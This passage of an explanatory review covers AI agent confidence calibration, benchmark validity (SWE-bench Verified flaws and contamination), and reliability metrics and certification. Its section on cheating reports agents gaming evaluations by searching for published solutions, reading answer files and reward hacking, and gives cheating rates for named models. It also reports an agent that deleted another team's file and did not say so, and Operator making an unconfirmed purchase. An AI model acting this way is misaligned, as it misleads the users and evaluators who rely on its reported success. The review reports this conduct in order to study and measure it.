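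A user deciding between her own answer and an agent's also needs to know how far to trust herself. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people can learn this by seeing an AI's predictions. The 300 participants, who had no medical training, estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type of immature cell associated with cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback, then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each one, and finally 180 without help.

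The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts. In the final test, only the group that had seen the original probabilities was better calibrated than at the start. Its calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' barely changed.

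The finding makes sense because the participants were much less accurate than the AI. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their initial estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain most of the time, so its confidence is a poor guide to how confident these participants should be. Someone who is right 70% of the time and copies an AI's 94% confidence will be 24 points too confident, but only five points too confident if the AI reports 75% instead.

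Participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells were difficult. All three groups got slightly better at telling the two kinds of cell apart, with no clear advantage for those who saw the cautious AI.

This is compatible with the harm that Li, Yang and colleagues found, because their participants used the AI's scores to decide whether to accept its answers, while the people judging blood cells made their final estimates alone. A cautious AI might therefore be useful in training, while accurate scores would be better for everyday use. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the accurate probabilities available and disclosing any changes made for teaching. The experiment did not test whether participants became better at deciding when to rely on an AI.

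### Confidence in parts of an answer

A long answer can contain both reliable and doubtful claims, so a single score may not show which part needs checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of them wrong. Some participants saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word. Participants could check the answers by following links or searching the web.

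None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The word-by-word display made them agree with the model more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without any display). People who saw a score for each reasoning step checked less, opening a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores. They also searched the web less often.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores for each step were clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But the model generated the scores itself, and such scores are often too high even when the answer is wrong. A user who relies on them instead of an independent source is still depending on the model.

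### Confidence over many steps

When an agent takes many steps, a score of 90% could mean that the next step is likely to be right, that the whole task is likely to succeed, or that the finished work is likely to be correct. These probabilities can be very different because small risks add up over a long task. Someone who sees 98% beside each of 50 steps could easily expect the task to succeed, but the chance of completing it without a mistake may be only about 36%.

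Agents can also change course, so an early confidence score is a poor predictor of the result. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five language models searched the web to answer difficult questions and were asked for a confidence score at each step. The researchers measured how well the scores separated successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averaged 0.85 for scores given at the end, but at most 0.60 halfway through and less than 0.70 when the task was 90% complete.

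In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different clues. It then found the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%. A user who stopped the agent at its lowest confidence would have done so one step before it found him. On one set of questions, the agents changed direction in 87% of attempts, an average of 8.5 times per attempt.

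Final scores can rank attempts well even when they are far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes agents that judged finished programming work done by the same underlying model. Across 100 tasks, agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but the work succeeded on only 35%. Users could still use such scores to decide which work to check first, but a high score would not justify skipping the check.

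At least one user study has tested confidence reports in a task with many steps, though with a simple simulated robot. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people to get a robot across a map with hidden craters. They could let it drive itself, steer it themselves or abandon the mission. In some missions, the robot first reported its confidence in reaching the goal, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulated attempts.

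People lost the robot significantly less often when they saw these reports than when they saw none. They also abandoned more missions, which was sensible if the route was too dangerous, but meant that some of the reduction in losses came from not finishing. Their trust in the robot did not rise significantly. Conlon and colleagues left participants who received random reports out of the test for losses, so any report might have made people more careful.

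The robot gave one forecast before it set off, so the study could not show how people respond when confidence changes along the way. Newer experiments with language models look at smaller decisions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read a conversation with an AI that is placing pieces in a pattern, judge its latest move, and decide whether to continue, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that divides a question into smaller tasks and asks for help with the ones where the AI has low confidence. But on three sets of safety-related tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

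None of these studies has varied the confidence shown by a language-model agent throughout a long task and measured whether users step in at the right times. The results from Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that users would do better to wait for the final score and ask the agent to start again if that score is low. That works for research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. A booking agent that pays for a flight halfway through its task can't start again so cheaply. Its developer could have it plan the whole trip first and show its confidence just before the first payment, when the traveller can still reject the plan without losing money.

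## Whether published scores measure what users need to know

Suppose a perfectly calibrated booking agent shows 90% confidence just before it pays for a trip. The trip then has a 90% chance of success as the developer defines it. If the developer counts any trip with the right cities and dates as a success, the traveller can't tell from the score whether she faces a nine-hour wait between flights. An average success rate has the same weakness. Either number can also mislead her if the developer weighs mistakes differently from her, tests the agent on different work, or gives it credit for results it got by cheating. The EU's AI Act does not settle these matters, since it leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

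### Which mistakes matter to users

In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) studied how accurate a system has to be before people find it acceptable. They looked at systems that detect events and can either miss an event or report one that never happened. In one example, a household with an electricity monitor runs its clothes dryer ten times. The monitor reports eight of those uses and mistakes the other two for a different appliance. It also reports the dryer twice when something else is running.

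Precision = correct reports ÷ all reports = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Recall = correct reports ÷ all actual uses = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Developers often combine the two in an F1 score, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that gives them equal weight. Systems with the same F1 score can behave very differently. Suppose a developer tests two home alarms on 30 occasions when a stranger enters a house:

| | Strangers detected (of 30) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
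|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious alarm | 18 | 2 | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Sensitive alarm | 27 | 18 | 60% | 90% | 72% |

To find out how people weigh the two kinds of mistake, Kay and colleagues surveyed 50 people about imaginary systems. Two were alarms that recognise the members of a household. One sends the owner a text message when a stranger comes in, and the other calls the police. For each system, participants read up to 16 descriptions with different levels of precision and recall, and rated how acceptable they found the accuracy. The formula that best predicted their answers was:

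Weighted accuracy = precisionʷ × recall¹⁻ʷ

The weight *w* is 0 for people who care only about recall, 1 for people who care only about precision, and 0.5 for people who value both equally. The table shows the estimates, including one from a second survey, in which 22 people answered questions about rain forecasts in Seattle.

| System | Weight on precision |
|---|---|
| Alarm that sends a text message | 0.36 |
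| Rain forecast | 0.46 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| App that locates colleagues at work | 0.49 |
| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |

Respondents strongly favored either precision or recall only for the alarm that sends a text message. The other weights are close enough to 0.5 that people may have valued the two equally. With a weight of 0.36, the sensitive alarm in the earlier example scores 78% and the cautious one 69%. With a weight of 0.53, the cautious alarm is slightly ahead, at 74% to 73%. The two systems in the survey detect strangers in the same way and differ only in what happens next. A false text message makes the owner glance at the phone, while a false call brings the police to the door.

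The same data can therefore be good enough for one use and not for another. Kay and colleagues give the example of a parent who uses an electricity monitor to enforce limits on television. A few false reports could start a family argument about who watched what, but they would hardly matter to someone looking for the appliance that uses the most power.

These ratings measure acceptability, which is closer to comfort than to reliance, and people may not know in advance what they will accept. In the rain survey, participants also rated the weather apps they already used, whose past accuracy Kay and colleagues knew. Participants found these apps more acceptable than imaginary apps with the same accuracy, and their ratings of the apps they used depended less on accuracy. Someone who says she would need 95% accuracy may be content with a less accurate app she already uses.

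A developer who publishes only a score combining precision and recall decides for every user how much each one matters. The earlier agent that warns travellers about fake holiday homes has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. A traveller with a week to spare can phone the owner after each warning, so she will care mostly about recall. A traveller who needs a room tonight may lose the last genuine one because of a false warning, so she also needs to know the precision. If the developer publishes both figures, each traveller can judge the agent by the mistakes that would hurt her.

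### When the tests differ from the work

In 2024 and 2025, AI developers regularly reported their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then changes the code, and automated tests determine whether it passes. Someone choosing a coding agent could easily assume that one scoring 80% would fix four out of five bugs in her own software.

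In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested whether software projects would accept code changes that pass the automated tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

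Maintainers disagree about what is acceptable, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect result. A model would score 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its changes. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke something else in the project or did not fix the problem.

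The models were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had only one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer could. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models may do better, but the automated tests would not show whether they do because they don't measure what the maintainers objected to.

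In February 2026, OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Many had tests that required details a programmer could not have known. For example, one problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

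About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that solved all the remaining problems would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of some problems. The problems come from public code that many AI developers use for training, so the models had seen some of the answers. This makes scores too high, while the unfair tests make them too low. Even a reader who knows about both faults cannot tell whether a score of 80% is too high or too low.

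Benchmarks can also leave out much of what using an agent is like. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) ask whether the difference between 24% and 26% on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of AI models, matters to someone who wants help booking a flight. They watched 31 people try simple tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The agents generally succeeded and impressed the participants, but participants often misjudged what the agents could do and struggled with the volume of messages. The agents also required users' trust before giving them reason for it, did not adapt to different ways of working, and were poor at recognising their own limits.

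The study by Shome and colleagues shows that two agents with equally high success rates could differ greatly in how easy they are to work with. This ease is a large part of comfort, and a success rate does not measure it. The study did not compare users' experiences with published scores, so it cannot show how far the scores overstate an agent's usefulness.

### Scores that agents earn by cheating

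An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it instead of doing the task, and may then appear to have a difficult skill that it has not demonstrated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what AI models can do. NIST, the US standards agency, calls one form of cheating "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

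Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate a score. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined the record of every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. When he told the models not to cheat and that cheating would count as failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

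A company that wanted an agent for similar problems with no published answers would be unwise to expect a 41.5% success rate. The true rate could be anywhere between that figure and the score with cheated tasks counted as failures, because the models might have solved some of those tasks if they had been unable to cheat.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI, now publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines rates from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

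| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Users can tell from these figures which models cheat rarely and which cheat often, but can't distinguish models with similar rates. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance may therefore explain the difference between 4.1% and 8.0%, but not the difference between 4.1% and 50.9%.

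The figures also don't predict how often an agent will cheat on other work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. That is higher than any rate in Gray Swan's results, which suggests that how often agents cheat depends heavily on the task and the opportunities it offers. Evaluators can also miss cases, and NIST warns that its counts show the cheating its tools detected and do not establish a model's absolute rate.

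A cheating rate would be more useful if developers measured it on the same tests as the success rate. Suppose a booking agent passes 80% of its test bookings and cheats on 8% of all the test bookings. Its honest success rate is at least 72%, even if every booking it cheated on counted as a pass. If it cheated on 62.8%, its honest success rate could be as low as 17.2%, and the published 80% would be almost useless. This subtraction doesn't work with Gray Swan's figures and a developer's own success rate, because they come from different tasks.

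Even a rough estimate of how often an agent cheats can change how a user checks its work. An agent that cheats may produce work that looks finished, so reading its summary may reveal most of its honest mistakes but little of its cheating. A traveller whose agent has a high cheating rate should therefore check the reservation on the airline's website rather than rely on the agent's summary.

### Measuring reliability as well as average success

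Better tests would make a success rate more accurate, but it would still be an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such an average hides much of what people need to know before they depend on an agent. They mention that OpenAI's Operator once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A mistake like that lowers the average by the same amount as an answer in the wrong format.

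One paper borrows four requirements from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposes 12 metrics to measure how well an agent meets them. An agent should behave consistently when it repeats a task, and cope with changes such as a rephrased request or a failed connection. It should also be able to predict its own failures, and do limited harm when it fails.

One of the metrics, outcome consistency, comes from running each task several times and recording the share of successful attempts, *p*:

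Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents each book 80% of trips correctly. Agent A always succeeds with eight of ten kinds of trip and always fails with the other two. Its success rate *p* is either 1 or 0 for each kind, so its outcome consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time with each kind, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

A traveller who knows which trips agent A gets wrong can book those herself and leave the others unchecked. With the same costs as before, she spends an average of 8 dollars a trip if she takes each kind of trip equally often. With agent B, she can't tell which bookings will fail, so her cheapest option is to check them all, at 18 dollars a trip. Agent A is therefore worth 10 dollars more per trip to her, although both agents have the same success rate.

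An agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The traveller still has to find out which trips agent A gets wrong. The score depends, too, on how many times each task is run. If a developer ran each task only five times, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because a few attempts can easily match by chance.

Other metrics concern an agent's confidence. The calibration metric is 1 when stated confidence matches actual success, and falls as the gap between them grows. Discrimination is the AUROC described earlier, with ties counted as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result (1 for a success and 0 for a failure). The table applies these metrics to three imaginary agents that all succeed 80% of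 the time. The last succeeds exactly as often as its confidence implies.

| Confidence the agent gives | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on half of the tasks, 65% on the rest | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the third agent helps users decide which results to check. The second is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every result the same confidence score, its overall success rate. The three agents have almost the same Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use as their overall measure of predictability. Users would learn more from seeing calibration and discrimination separately.

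Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, an average would make it look excellent. They suggest treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet.

Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks using these metrics found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Users who see an agent's success rate rise from one version to the next should therefore not assume that the agent has also become more consistent or better at recognising its failures.

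These results are about agents and don't show whether the metrics would help people rely on those agents. Twelve numbers are a lot to take in, given how much trouble people had with the four in a confusion matrix. A developer could turn some of the metrics into plain statements, such as "If you ask for the same trip twice, you may get a good booking once and a bad one the next time."

### Certificates and labels

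Another proposal is to certify how reliable a system is for a particular kind of task. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a way to do this without access to the system's internals. An evaluator asks the system each question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by how often they appear. The evaluator then uses a person's judgment or an answer key to find how far down the ranking the first acceptable answer is.

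For example, an evaluator might ask a booking agent to plan each of 99 past trips ten times. Suppose the most frequent plan is acceptable for 80 of the trips. For another 12, the most frequent plan is unacceptable but the second most frequent is acceptable. For the remaining seven, an acceptable plan ranks third or lower, or never appears.

Reliability level = trips where the most frequent plan is acceptable ÷ (number of trips + 1) = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

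The reliability level is an estimate of how often the agent's most frequent plan is acceptable, and Mouzouni points out that it can be too high. A more cautious evaluator could report a lower limit with 95% confidence, which is about 73% in this example.

The method's guarantee applies to a set of plans, so the traveller still has to choose between them. For a 90% guarantee, the evaluator finds how many of the most frequent plans are needed to include an acceptable one for at least 90 of the 99 trips. Here the number is two, because the top two plans are enough for 92 trips. On a new trip, there is then at least a 90% chance that the top two plans include an acceptable one, or that the method warns that a good plan may lie outside those the agent produced.

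The warning weakens the guarantee. If the agent gives the same plan all ten times, the method has no second plan to offer, so it adds the warning automatically. The guarantee then holds even if the plan is wrong, so the traveller learns little from it.

The guarantee also holds only if new tasks are of the same kind as those the evaluator sampled. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a reliability level of 94.6% on school mathematics problems, but that figure does not measure how well it would plan a holiday. Mouzouni tested the method only on systems that answer a question in one turn, so it is unproven for agents that take many steps.

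Many developers use a language model to grade their tests because human graders are slow and expensive. In Mouzouni's experiments, a language model that judged each answer once approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers. A success rate based on such a judge could be far too high, so users have good reason to ask who or what did the grading.

Few travellers would read a certificate like this, but a company could turn it into a label, like the energy ratings on household appliances. People can use a label without understanding the metric, as long as they trust the auditor. Some facts that would justify this trust, such as who paid for the audit, are easy to publish. For example, Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

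Even an honest auditor's label leaves out information that users could act on. The agent that booked a company's business trips in an earlier example would qualify for a label that required 95% success, but the company could not have learned from the label alone to check only the trips with several stops. A label that gave both rates, 99% for simple return trips and 80% for trips with several stops, would take little more space and show travellers which bookings to check.
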